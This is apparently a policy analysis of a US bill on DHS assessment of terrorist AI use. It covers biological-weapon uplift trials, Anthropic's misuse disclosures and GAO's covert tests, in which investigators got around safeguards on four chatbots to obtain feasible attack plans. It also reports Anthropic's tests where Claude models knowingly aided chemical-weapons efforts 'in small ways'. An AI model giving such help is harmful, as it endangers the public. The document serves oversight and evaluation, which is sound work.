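SecureBio and RAND, a research organization, later went through the participants' chats and notebooks to find out why. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined one of the harder tasks, which began with choices that participants could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis suggested that 56 people with AI had got those choices right and only 12 of them had succeeded in the laboratory, which made poor laboratory skills look like the main problem. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination that could have worked, so the success rate in the laboratory was as high as 41% (12 out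 of 29) rather than 21% (12 out of 56).

This was partly because the AI models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so a repeat of the trial would probably find more uplift. The size of the increase is uncertain, because the 29 people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers, so better advice might not have raised the others to 41%.

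None of this tests whether someone could get the supplies. The trial gave every participant a fully equipped laboratory, and Hong and colleagues warned that the results don't show whether participants could have set one up themselves. A terrorist would also have to buy materials and work for weeks without anyone noticing. AI might help with the planning, but it can't deliver the materials or stop a supplier from reporting the buyer to the police.

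On balance, the evidence from 2026 has weakened the argument that novices lack the skill. The argument about materials and equipment is stronger, though researchers have tested it less.

Nearly all of these studies concern biology, so DHS shouldn't apply them to the other three kinds of weapon. The main obstacle to building a nuclear bomb is getting the nuclear material, which no chatbot can supply. Radiological weapons also depend on getting radioactive material.

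Chemical weapons give more cause for worry, but there is less research on people. *AIが生物兵器を生む日* ("The day AI gives birth to bioweapons"), in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition (2026), described a well-known experiment in which researchers ran a drug-discovery AI in reverse and it generated 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. The molecules existed only on a computer, and the article added that quite a few scientists think existing safeguards are sufficient. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported that in Anthropic's tests two Claude models had knowingly supported efforts toward chemical weapons "in small ways". Those tests showed that the models would sometimes help, but not that anyone became more able to make a weapon.

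### What developers now say about their models

Developers have become less confident that their models are too weak to help meaningfully with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI, wrote that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that leading models had become better than people with doctorates at solving laboratory problems.

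Anthropic wrote in September that its 2025 models had been "well below the threshold" at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. It said it "cannot make that same assurance" about today's models. It therefore put stronger limits on biological questions in Claude Fable 5 and other recent models.

Anthropic already treats several models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, as able to give people with a basic technical background significant help with known chemical or biological weapons. But it concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise needed to design new ones. That conclusion relied heavily on a few experts, apparently only three for chemical weapons, and Anthropic disclosed no outside check of it.

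These statements mean that the companies can't rule out serious help, not that their models have been shown to provide it. Developers also apply safeguards, so a terrorist may get less help from a model than testers can. The statements give DHS good reason to stop relying on trials of 2025 models, but they don't include a new figure for uplift.

### The biological cases in Anthropic's report

Anthropic's September report is the best public evidence of what people have actually tried. It describes five biological cases, all involving working scientists.

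| Subject of the work | What happened |
|---|---|
| A grant application, linked to a military research institute, to make a virus more transmissible | Anthropic's filter blocked the requests. Claude later helped edit related research papers. |
| How a virus with pandemic potential adapts to mammals | The filter confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. |
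| A grant application on how a family of viruses evades immune defenses | Claude Opus 5 drafted all of it in about an hour. |
| Venoms, as a source of painkillers and other drugs | The work went ahead largely unimpeded. |
| Computer redesign of toxins for a national research program | The work went ahead largely unimpeded. |

The last two projects got through because Anthropic had designed its filter to keep novices away from known weapons, and these projects involved trained people studying new compounds that could become medicines. The third got through because its stated aim was to weaken a virus.

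Anthropic wrote of the scientists that "we do not assert that they intended harm". But it worried that some users hid their location or used resellers to get around its ban on access from their countries, and that the toxin researcher asked Claude to keep progress reports vague. In a separate check of 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions, the company found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

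Anthropic tied none of the five cases to a terrorist group. It reported links only to state and military institutions, and it did not accuse the scientists of planning an attack. DHS would therefore need other evidence to count any of the cases under the bill. Anthropic also did not treat the cases as evidence that a biological threat assisted by Claude was imminent.

Press coverage was less careful. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, began by reporting that Anthropic had blocked efforts by "bad actors". But in the five biological cases, the company didn't claim to know that the researchers were bad actors, and in three it had not blocked most of the work.

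Several experts also thought that the cases had innocent explanations. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, told the physician and journalist Céline Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report: could AI + synthetic biology = bioweapons?*, that all the pathogens were current public health threats, so studying them was not suspicious in itself. He said a military institute's involvement doesn't prove there is a weapons program either, since the US military studies infectious diseases to protect its troops. He acknowledged that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons program, but said scientists may also just want the best tools for their careers. To judge a case, he would want to see the researcher's publications, the funding, and evidence that the country has an active weapons program. DHS could get some of this from the intelligence agencies, but Anthropic mostly can't.

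Other critics worried more about the lack of rules. Gounder reported that Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for finding and disclosing the cases but noted that its efforts were voluntary. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, complained that "we're counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction", as Common Dreams reported. Gounder pointed out that Anthropic didn't reveal which competitor's model received the requests that Claude had refused, or whether that model answered them, which an assessment of uplift would depend on.

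### DHS's report of 2024

DHS has done a similar assessment before. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required the department to assess how AI could increase or reduce CBRN threats. DHS's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office wrote the report, according to Digital Policy Alert. The White House received it in late April 2024, and it became public on 24 June.

A Department of Homeland Security (DHS) report warned that wide access to AI could give attackers an "enhanced ability to conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024). That is close to the bill's wording. The report also connected the danger to gaps in US biological and chemical security rules, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Releases Report on Impact of AI on CBRN Threats*. Defense One's *DHS details how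 AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) noted that DHS expected AI to help defenders too, and that access to laboratories was still an obstacle for attackers.

DHS recommended outside testing of AI models before release and reporting of hazards found afterwards, according to MeriTalk journalist Dille. The bill's clause on recommendations would let DHS propose both measures again. Inglesby's complaint two years later suggests that the first attempt achieved little, at least on mandatory testing.

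The 2024 report is a useful precedent because it assessed what AI might make possible without needing a list of incidents. It shows that DHS can produce a public report on this subject in about six months. But it was a single report, written under a presidential order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. It also came before nearly all the trials described above, so an update would have much better evidence.

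### Why a count near zero proves little

The bill's emphasis on incidents from a single year is better suited to assessing propaganda than to assessing weapons that terrorists almost never manage to use. As another invented example, suppose that 50 people a year try to attack with such a weapon, and that better AI raises each person's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
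| Attempts a year | 50 | 50 |
| Chance that each succeeds | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Successful attacks, on average | One in 20 years | One in 4 years |
| Chance of six years without one | 74% | 22% |

The danger has grown fivefold, yet there is more than a one-in-five chance that none of the bill's six reports would have a successful attack to describe. Counting attempts wouldn't reveal the change, because their number is the same. DHS might also learn of only one or two of the 50 attempts, since people planning such an attack try to hide it.

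The count could also rise without anyone becoming more able to build a weapon, for example if an AI company began referring more refused requests to the FBI.

DHS should report how much AI helps people make these weapons separately from the number of incidents. For each known case, it could record whether the chatbot refused, whether a specialist found the answer correct, and whether the answer got the person past an obstacle. To assess the wider threat, it would have to rely on trials of current models with people of different skill levels. In a year with no incidents, DHS should still describe the trial results and should not present the lack of incidents as evidence that the risk is low.

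## What the public version could and could not contain

If a specialist found that a chatbot had corrected a real mistake in someone's plan for a chemical weapon, the finding would be among the most valuable in the assessment, but DHS could hardly post the details online. The bill allows a secret part alongside the public one, though some information would not fit in either part.

### Sorting the material

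In effect, Scott's text would have DHS put each piece of information through three checks:

1. Is it classified? If so, it can go only in the optional classified annex.
2. If not, does it carry the designation For Official Use Only? If so, it can't appear in the unclassified part.
3. If not, would the Freedom of Information Act or another law keep it from the public? If so, it can't appear there either.

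DHS can put whatever is left in the unclassified part, which it must post on a public website. The bill doesn't require DHS to include everything that passes all three checks.

The Freedom of Information Act gives any person a right to see federal records, and people can enforce it in court, as the National Archives' *What's the distinction between CUI and FOIA* explains. The act has nine exemptions. One covers classified information, which would be in the annex anyway. DHS would probably rely most on these:

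| Exemption | What it protects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Confidential business information | An AI company's account of how its filter spots questions about weapons |
| 5 | Internal deliberations | An email in which an analyst argues that a case is too weak to include |
| 6 and 7(C) | Personal privacy | The name of a teenager who asked a chatbot about ISIS but committed no crime |
| 7(A) | Pending investigations and trials | Chat records that prosecutors plan to use in court |
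| 7(D) | Confidential sources | The identity of an informant in an ISIS chat group |
| 7(E) | Investigative techniques | How the FBI links an anonymous chatbot account to a person |
| 7(F) | People's physical safety | A chatbot's correct advice on making a poison gas, taken from an FBI file |

The exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act normally allow an agency to withhold information but don't require it to. Since 2016, an agency has been able to use them only if it foresees harm from disclosure or another law forbids disclosure. On a cautious reading, the bill is stricter, because the unclassified part of the report "shall not contain" information that would not be available under the act. For example, DHS could ordinarily choose to release an internal memo on how its analysts had counted incidents, but under the bill a cautious lawyer might advise that the unclassified part could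 not include the memo's contents.

### An old label that DHS still uses

The label "For Official Use Only" is being phased out. In November 2010, President Obama ordered agencies to replace it and similar labels with a single system called Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI). The Homeland Security Digital Library's *Restricted Collection Rules of Use* describes both labels as "designations, not classifications" for unclassified material that may be unsuitable for the public.

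The change has been slow. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Annual Report to the President of the United States* shows that by the end of the 2024 budget year, DHS had finished its CUI policy but had no date for bringing its computer systems into compliance. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence did not expect to have a policy until the end of 2029. In September 2026, the oversight office reminded agencies in *ISOO Notice 2026-07* that they must all have a CUI program.

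The Coast Guard, which is part of DHS, has told its staff to switch to the label Controlled Unclassified Information "effective immediately", according to Barido, in *Coast Guard Adopts Controlled Unclassified Information Framework*. But in January 2026 the journalist Ken Klippenstein obtained a draft DHS threat assessment that was still marked For Official Use Only, which the new label should have replaced, according to his article *Leaked Doc*.

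Under the bill, the old For Official Use Only mark would be enough by itself to keep information out of the public part. Under the federal rules on controlled unclassified information (CUI), in the eCFR's *CUI Program Management*, agencies must decide what to release under the Freedom of Information Act from a document's content, whatever its marking. The Defense Department took the same approach to the old mark, and its guidance, which the Federation of American Scientists keeps online, warned that the mark did not automatically make information exempt.

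The bill doesn't mention CUI. Read literally, it would let DHS withhold a harmless paragraph marked For Official Use Only, but not the same paragraph marked CUI. Federal rules require staff who reuse old material that qualifies as CUI to replace the old label with the new one. If DHS followed those rules, the bill's ban would cover little. Agencies can get waivers for old markings, but *ISOO Notice 2026-08* limits these to material that stays inside the agency.

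DHS would probably treat Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) as For Official Use Only information under a new name and withhold both. Congress could prevent this by deleting the reference to For Official Use Only. The exemptions in the table already cover most information that could do real harm, and each requires a reason.

### Who decides

Few officials can classify new information. Agencies across the government reported giving that power to 1,661 people in the 2024 budget year, though many more can copy an existing classification into a new document. The old DHS label was much easier to apply. DHS's *Management Directive 11042.1* allowed any employee or contractor to put it on information in listed categories, and supervisors could put it on other material too. The policy also covered sensitive information that DHS received from outside the government, which could include a report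 from an AI company.

The new system requires a basis in law, regulation or government-wide policy, but some of its categories are broad. The National Archives' *CUI Category* entry for homeland security enforcement covers sensitive information from DHS's civil and criminal enforcement work if its disclosure "could adversely impact the mission of the Department". DHS could easily argue that most case files qualify.

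DHS would therefore largely decide what the public learned. Only people with authorized access to a document can challenge its CUI label, which they can do anonymously. Anyone else could file a Freedom of Information request and then sue, but that can take years, and by then a report on the chatbots of 2027 would be largely out of date.

The White House could also intervene. In March 2026, a week into the war with Iran, it held back a bulletin for police that DHS's intelligence office had drafted, according to Jao, Hesson and Bose (2026), in *White House halts security bulletin warning of Iran-related threats*. An official told them that the draft lacked insight and was badly written, and DHS said that White House review was normal. Cooke and Hesson (2026) reported that two weeks later the FBI and other agencies did warn police of an elevated threat from Iran's government, while the White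 House was playing down the danger in public. The draft may have been poor, but nothing in the AI bill would stop the White House from reviewing the assessment or asking DHS to soften it.

### Material with nowhere to go

Suppose a fusion center writes a useful but sensitive note on how a local suspect disguised questions to a chatbot. The note isn't classified, so it doesn't naturally belong in a classified annex. If it carries the old label, it can't go in the unclassified part either. The ban seems to apply to the unclassified part, not just to the copy on the website, so on a strict reading DHS couldn't include the note in the unclassified text it sends to Congress.

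DHS could get around this by putting the note in the classified annex, since classified documents often contain unclassified paragraphs, or by mentioning the case at the briefing that must follow each report. But most local police, who might have the most use for the note, have no security clearance and couldn't read the annex. DHS would have to send them a separate bulletin. A third part of the report, unclassified but restricted to Congress and the police, would be a neater solution.

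### One invented case

Suppose that in 2027 a man in Ohio makes ISIS posters with an image generator and asks a commercial chatbot how to make a poison gas. The chatbot refuses, so he downloads another model, which answers him and corrects a mistake in his notes. An informant in his chat group alerts the FBI, and the National Security Agency intercepts messages to him from an ISIS recruiter abroad. The FBI arrests him in November. His trial is still months away when the first report is due on 1 March 2028.

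| Fact | Most likely place | Why |
|---|---|---|
| He made ISIS posters with AI | Public text | The criminal charges already mention it |
| One chatbot refused and another model answered | Public text, if prosecutors agree | Disclosure might affect the trial |
| The recruiter's messages | Annex | Classified |
| The informant's role | Annex if classified, otherwise nowhere | Confidential source |
| The mistake that the model corrected | Annex if classified, otherwise nowhere | It could help someone else |
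| A fusion center's note on friends who had shared the posters | Nowhere | For Official Use Only, and a privacy risk |

DHS could satisfy the bill with one sentence, such as "An individual used generative AI to create propaganda and seek information about chemical weapons." That would be accurate but almost useless. A better version would say that one chatbot refused, a second model answered, and a government chemist thought the answer had removed an obstacle. This would tell readers that the AI had made the man more dangerous without telling them how to make the gas.

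If the FBI had only watched him, there would be no public charges, the file would probably carry a restrictive label, and DHS might leave the incident out of the public version. The public cases would therefore be mostly prosecutions. If he pleaded guilty in 2029, the court record would contain far more detail, but DHS would have no duty to revisit a case from 2027.

### What DHS publishes now

The closest thing to the proposed report is DHS's Homeland Threat Assessment, a public survey of dangers ranging from fentanyl to cyberattacks. The latest known edition, for 2025, came out in October 2024. According to MeriTalk, DHS expected foreign terrorist organizations and domestic violent extremists to use generative AI "to support their operations, messaging, and recruitment". DHS also warned that people had found ways around the rules meant to stop chatbots from giving out bomb-making instructions.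 Most of the other AI warnings that MeriTalk described concerned hackers and foreign influence campaigns. The terrorism forecast names no group or incident, so the analysis of actual cases required by the bill would be a clear improvement.

DHS is supposed to publish the assessment every year, but as of mid-March 2026 it had not published one since President Trump returned to office, according to The Independent's *DHS hasn’t published a threat report since Trump took office* (2026). The 2026 edition was still missing on 30 July, when the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Failure to Protect* (2026) appeared. That report is fiercely critical and evidently comes from the committee's Democrats. The leaked draft shows that DHS had written at least a version by January, so a lack of analysts does not fully explain the delay.

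A legal requirement might not have made much difference, because administrations of both parties have missed a deadline much like the one in the AI bill. A 2019 law required the FBI and DHS to produce five yearly reports on domestic terrorism. *Failure to Protect* acknowledges that the Biden administration never released the one due in 2024, and none had appeared in Trump's second term. Congress has since extended the requirement for another five years.

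The intelligence agencies still publish a yearly assessment. ODNI (2026) released the latest on 18 March, the day the agencies' leaders presented it to the Senate Intelligence Committee. The 34-page document rated lone attackers the most likely terrorist threat to the country, Fox News reported. A public hearing on a fixed date probably helps get the report out on time, since a director who came without it would have to explain why. But a report published on time can still have gaps, and the Senate Democrats complained that this one did not mention domestic terrorism.

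DHS sometimes chooses to comment publicly on terrorists' use of AI. On the eve of the 25th anniversary of the September 11 attacks, a DHS spokesperson said terrorists were "increasingly experimenting with generative AI", including to explore the use of explosives and biological agents, according to ABC News' *Federal bulletin issued ahead of 9/11 anniversary* (2026). The quoted remarks included no examples. If DHS has evidence about biological agents, it would be much more important than another statement about propaganda, and a good assessment would at least include the number of cases the claim is based on.

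### How other governments do it

Europol has published a terrorism report every year since 2007. European Union countries send it their counts of attacks and arrests, which it sorts by ideology. Readers can learn a lot about the overall threat from these totals without an informant being exposed. But Europol gave no figures with its warning about AI propaganda in the 2025 edition, so its report would be a good model for the form of a DHS report but not for the AI content.

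The 2025 threat assessment from Singapore's Internal Security Department described, without naming them, teenagers who had turned to AI chatbots, one to write a pledge of allegiance to ISIS and another for instructions on making ammunition. These cases show readers what people ask chatbots for, which Europol's general warning doesn't. But Singapore can detain terrorism suspects without trial, so officials there may have less reason to worry about prejudicing a jury. DHS would often have to wait until a prosecution was over before publishing similar details.

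In Britain, a lawyer from outside the security agencies reviews the terrorism laws every year. The current reviewer, Jonathan Hall, can see secret material, and the government must put his report before Parliament. His report on 2023 has a chapter on generative AI that covers propaganda, attack planning and chatbots that might radicalize lonely users. In it, Hall suggested that ministers consider a new offense for programs designed to stir up hatred. The chapter is mostly legal analysis, with few real incidents to draw on. The report came out in July 2025, more than eighteen months after the end of the year it covered.

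Hall's independence is the most useful feature for Congress to copy. A reader who distrusts the British government can still learn something from a reviewer who has seen the secret evidence and has no need to defend the agencies. Under the American bill, DHS alone would describe the threat and decide how much of that description to release.

### How much to publish

Former officials have argued that silence from DHS leaves people unprepared. Tom Warrick, a former DHS counterterrorism policy official, called the silence "baffling" during the Iran war. Ed Davis, who led Boston's police at the time of the marathon bombing, wanted specific updates. HSToday's *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026) also criticized the lack of a formal alert. The top Democrats on the House homeland security panel and its counterterrorism subcommittee wrote that Americans were "in the dark", according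 to Bloomberg Law's *Top Democrats Cite Iran in Push for Homeland Terrorism Hearing* (2026).

These complaints concern urgent warnings, which a yearly report on old incidents can't provide. But a parent might still learn from it what AI-made recruiting videos look like, and a voter could use it to judge whether a proposed law on chatbots addressed anything terrorists do.

A better argument for publication is that outsiders could check the report. Researchers could point out that a supposed ISIS video came from a supporter, or that there is little evidence for the "workshops" Scott's office described. They could not correct mistakes in a secret annex. Publication would also pressure agencies, because a member of Congress could ask why nobody had adopted a measure that DHS had recommended three years in a row.

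A careless report could help attackers. If DHS named the model that had answered a question about poison gas and described the wording that worked, attackers could copy the method. The report could also accidentally expose a source. If only four people knew about a plan and one was an informant, the other three might identify the informant from a single accurate sentence. Even small totals can be risky, since "one case in Ohio" may be enough to identify someone.

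Public reports could also give terrorist groups publicity. If DHS said that ISIS's AI videos were highly effective, ISIS could quote it to impress recruits. DHS could reduce this risk by describing failures as well as successes, and by not reprinting the posters. Keeping the whole subject secret would achieve little, because the groups already publish their propaganda and journalists already write about it.

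Raw intelligence can mislead people too. In February 2026 the FBI told California police that Iran had allegedly "aspired" to launch drones at the state from a ship. When the alert became public, the White House press secretary denied that any such threat had ever existed. Readers could not tell whether the FBI had passed on a serious plan or a rumor. A yearly report could at least state how confident analysts were, and the extra months should help them rule out rumors.

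The danger to lawful speech is harder to manage. An official report that linked a movement to terrorism could damage people who had only posted legal memes. *Failure to Protect* notes that the administration called two protesters whom immigration officers had killed in Minneapolis "domestic terrorists" despite a lack of evidence. Secrecy wouldn't protect people, because DHS could put the same memes in a restricted file, where nobody outside could object. It would be safer to publish the standard for including someone and leave out the names of people who face no charges.

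Most of the good reasons for secrecy apply to particular details, such as a name, a recipe or an informant's position in a group. They rarely justify hiding how DHS searched, how many cases it found, what kinds of AI were involved or whether the AI helped. DHS should publish this information by default, combining categories when the numbers are very small. It should also state roughly how many cases it left for the annex, so readers can tell whether the public cases are most of the total or a small share.

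## Whether a yearly report would help, and what else Congress could require

Even a frank, well-designed assessment would help only if DHS delivered it and someone acted on it. Congress orders so many reports that nobody has a good measure of how often agencies deliver them or how often anyone acts on them.

### Late, missing and unread reports

The Congressional Research Service counted more than 3,000 reporting requirements in the laws Congress passed in 2017 and 2018, and its search probably missed some. It warned that it is hard to check whether agencies report on time, because there is no complete list of the reports they owe or have sent, and some deadlines are vague.

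*Who is complying with the CMRA?* (2026) gives a newer, rough idea of what the public can find. It compared the House Clerk's list of 3,297 reporting requirements with the 1,057 reports in a GovInfo collection, where agencies are supposed to send copies under the Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act. It matched reports to only 266 of the requirements, about 8%.

Agencies didn't necessarily ignore the other 92%. The collection only began in October 2023, the law doesn't cover every report, and the matching relied partly on an AI model that surely missed some matches. An agency can also deliver a report to Congress and forget the public copy. The Clerk's list itself omits some reports, including several required of DHS's Coast Guard. The 8% figure is therefore a poor measure of lateness, but it suggests that people can't count on finding a required report online.

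Congress has known about the problem for decades. GAO's *A Systematic Management Approach Is Needed for Congressional Reporting Requirements* (1981) criticized Congress for not properly recording which reports it received, following up on late ones or monitoring whether anybody used them. There still seems to be no systematic evidence on how many members or staff read the reports Congress orders.

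Some agencies send required reports to Congress very late. According to Legis1's summary of a GAO review, the State Department's late reports on international agreements were overdue by an average of 2.3 reporting cycles. DHS's missing Homeland Threat Assessment and the overdue reports on domestic terrorism are closer to what Scott's bill would require, and they are a good reason to expect delays.

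Congress could give the deadline more force by tying funding to it. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2017 spending law that barred the State Department from committing certain funds for Central America until it had sent Congress a spending plan. Congress could hold back part of the DHS secretary's office budget until DHS posted the AI assessment online. DHS might rush out a thin document, but Congress would at least have something to criticize.

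### Reports that made a difference

The Pentagon's yearly report on sexual assault in the armed forces shows that a required report can help change the law. The May 2013 edition included a confidential survey, which suggested that about 26,000 service members had experienced unwanted sexual contact in 2012, though the military had received only 3,374 reports. That December, Congress sharply limited commanders' power to overturn convictions by military juries. An Air Force general had already provoked outrage by throwing out a pilot's conviction, so the report wasn't the only cause, but the 26,000 figure became central to the debate.

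The figure had such an effect because it estimated the cases nobody had reported. A DHS list of known AI incidents would be more like the 3,374. DHS can't survey terrorists, but AI companies' figures on banned accounts could fill some of the gap.

Outsiders have also corrected a required report. In April 2004 the State Department's yearly terrorism report put the number of international attacks in 2003 at 190, the lowest since 1969. Two academics, Alan Krueger and David Laitin, examined the data and argued that the optimistic conclusion was wrong. The department found that it had left out attacks from late in the year, and raised the total to 208 and the number of deaths from 307 to 625. The next year, the new National Counterterrorism Center took over the statistics.

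DHS already has a similar duty. A January 2021 defense law required it to report on deepfakes within a year and then annually for five years, the same timetable as in Scott's bill. The requirement has attracted little public attention. In 2025, Congress passed a major deepfake law, the Take It Down Act. Its Senate sponsors, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, campaigned for it alongside teenage victims. This is only one example, but it suggests that a few well-documented cases may influence Congress more than a general survey of a technology.

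Recommendations can also matter if someone turns them into law. In 2018 Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which the Congressional Research Service gives as an example of a required study. The commission wrote reports and drafted legislative text, and Congress put several of its proposals into defense bills. But the commission was independent and had its own staff, whereas DHS would have to clear any proposal for new AI laws with a White House that might not want them.

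### GAO's covert tests

Congress can also learn about the danger by having the chatbots tested. Senator Maggie Hassan asked GAO how people could misuse commercial AI to threaten national security and the economy. After talking to experts, GAO chose two scenarios: a bombing meant to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid. It picked the four most-used platforms as of April 2026, randomly assigned two to each scenario and ran the tests without telling the companies.

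GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each produced a feasible plan in less than 12 hours. The requests triggered safeguards on all four platforms, but the investigators got around them each time. To prevent misuse, GAO didn't publish its prompts or reveal which model produced which plan.

The investigators worked out with experts which parts of the plans they could safely verify, then checked those parts through research, surveillance and interviews. One of the people they consulted was a bomb squad commander from a big-city fire department, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's technology and cybersecurity audits, said the experts had confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect, according to FedScoop's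 *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

The plans contained mistakes. Mascaro reported that one put roads in the wrong places and another overlooked high walls that would have made the targets hard to see. GAO still judged that the information from each platform was enough to plan and carry out an attack.

GAO acknowledged that the information "wasn't new" but argued that the platforms had combined it into viable plans within hours, rather than the weeks or months it would otherwise take. If that is right, the chatbots would save a terrorist a lot of work without revealing any secrets. But GAO's summary describes no comparison group working without AI, so the "weeks or months" looks like a judgment rather than a measurement, and the tests did not establish that the chatbots would make a terrorist more capable.

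GAO also tested each platform only once, which can show that a failure is possible but not how often it happens or which company has the best safeguards. GAO called misuse of the technology a "growing risk" to national and economic security. The tests clearly support calling it a risk, but a single round can't show that it is growing.

GAO appears to have made no recommendations, because the report's table of contents goes from the test results to "concluding observations" and then to the companies' comments. This is a little disappointing after ten months of work, though GAO usually addresses its recommendations to federal agencies, and this audit covered private products.

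### How the companies replied

All four companies told GAO that their products had improved since the tests. Google pointed out that GAO had used earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged "the work that remains". SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it worked to improve safety with each release.

Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content from an AI system by lying about the purpose of a request. But it said it couldn't verify GAO's findings and objected to the comparison between models. The objection to the comparison is reasonable, because GAO ran one test on each platform and used different tasks. The complaint about verification is harder to assess from outside. ABC News reported that GAO shared its findings with companies that asked, but it is unclear how much detail they received.

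One company, which Walsh didn't name, reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts. It classed about a third of the responses as harmless answers, a third as refusals and a third as attempts to steer the user toward something less harmful. Walsh said this was "almost showing off their safeguards". He had a point, because GAO still got the information it wanted. A safeguard that works most of the time will stop many casual users but is much less reassuring against someone who keeps trying.

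### What a test can and can't replace

DHS wouldn't have to wait for a terrorist to act if it relied on tests. An investigator can test a new model in the week of its release, whereas DHS learns of an incident only after someone has misused the model and someone else has noticed. GAO could also run the same scenarios on newer models to check the companies' claims of improvement. A drop in known incidents wouldn't show that the models had improved, since terrorists might only have become better at hiding.

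But GAO's investigators chose the scenarios themselves, so they could find only the kinds of misuse they had thought of. They probably wouldn't have tested whether a chatbot could help fighters copy motorcycle jumps from a film, as Boko Haram did. The tests also don't show whether terrorists want this kind of help, or whether they would give up after a few refusals. The investigators stopped at a plan, so they didn't have to buy materials, recruit anyone or avoid arrest for months.

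Tests are therefore most useful for assessing CBRN weapons risks, because attempts are rare and waiting for one to succeed would be too dangerous. Records are more useful for assessing propaganda. Anyone can show without a covert investigation that a chatbot can write a persuasive speech, but only real cases can show whether such a speech persuaded a recruit.

GAO's results were about seven months old when they came out in November 2026, which is fairly quick compared with the bill's timetable. Congress could order GAO to repeat the tests every year and require DHS to respond to the results in its assessment. The bill does neither, although DHS could choose to discuss the results.

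### Pfluger's unanswered request

In March 2026, while his bill was waiting in the Senate, Pfluger asked GAO to study much the same subject. His letter, posted by the House Committee on Homeland Security, uses the bill's phrase "not well understood" to describe the challenges. He asked how AI had changed extremists' ability to conduct terrorism and the work of federal law enforcement and intelligence agencies, and how those agencies cooperate with technology companies to limit terrorist use of AI.

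The request is broader than the bill in some useful ways. It covers "violent extremists and other illicit actors" without mentioning the State Department's list, so GAO could study an American neo-Nazi group as easily as ISIS. Pfluger also asked about agentic AI, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human help. The letter refers to "terrorist activities" in general, so GAO would have no reason to leave out ordinary bombings.

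GAO would also be a more independent judge than DHS. If fusion centers were failing to record AI use, or the FBI wasn't passing cases on, GAO could criticize them openly, while DHS would be assessing its own work. But the intelligence agencies have resisted GAO's auditors in the past, and GAO can't make AI companies hand over their records. A single study would be less useful than six for following a trend.

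As of early December 2026, GAO had published no answer, and it was not publicly known whether work had started. GAO takes up requests from committee and subcommittee chairs before those from most other members, so the request from Pfluger, who chairs the counterterrorism subcommittee, should have had high priority. If GAO started promptly and took as long as it did on the covert tests, it could finish around January 2027. The first DHS assessment could not be due before late 2027, even if Congress passed the bill immediately.

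Pfluger will lose the chair in January, when Democrats take control of the House. That might slow the study, but GAO lets members join a request while work is in progress. Seth Magaziner of Rhode Island, the subcommittee's top Democrat, received a copy of the letter, and if he or another senior Democrat joined, the study would have support from both parties. Pfluger could also ask GAO for a status briefing and tell the public what he learns.

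If GAO answers the first question well, Congress will have a reasonable picture of the problem without needing a new law. It would still need DHS, or someone else, to keep it up to date.

### Hassan's hearings

Hassan, who will lead the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January, has said one of her first hearings will cover AI risks and ways to improve safety. She argued after GAO's report that "the AI public safety threat is no longer theoretical". No date or witness list for the hearing was public by early December.

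A hearing could produce some information much faster than a yearly report. Hassan could ask executives from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and SpaceXAI how many accounts they had closed over suspected terrorism in the past year, and how many they had referred to the FBI. She could also ask DHS officials for the evidence behind the department's September warning about explosives and biological agents. The committee can subpoena documents if its members vote to do so, or if Hassan and the senior Republican agree.

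Senators could waste a hearing on dramatic quotes from GAO's report. Pfluger's subcommittee learned few facts about AI from its 2025 hearing, partly because the witnesses had few to offer. Hassan would probably learn more from company investigators, who have read the actual conversations, than from chief executives.

The hearing could also affect Scott's bill. As chair, Hassan will decide whether the committee votes on a new version, and she could add a requirement for tests or for information from companies. Or she might decide that a report on terrorists' use of AI is too small a response. Her statement that Congress must "act" suggests she wants more than another study.

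### Proposals that would bind developers

Several proposals would go much further than Scott's. The most prominent in September 2026 was a draft that John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating with Cruz and Klobuchar. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the draft would create a "duty of care" requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of a model it considered unsafe, though the company could challenge that decision in federal court.

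The senators disagreed about testing. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to check whether the most powerful models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or nuclear weapons. Another dispute was over a provision in the draft that would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks. No text was public by mid-September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The talks had stalled by the end of that month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

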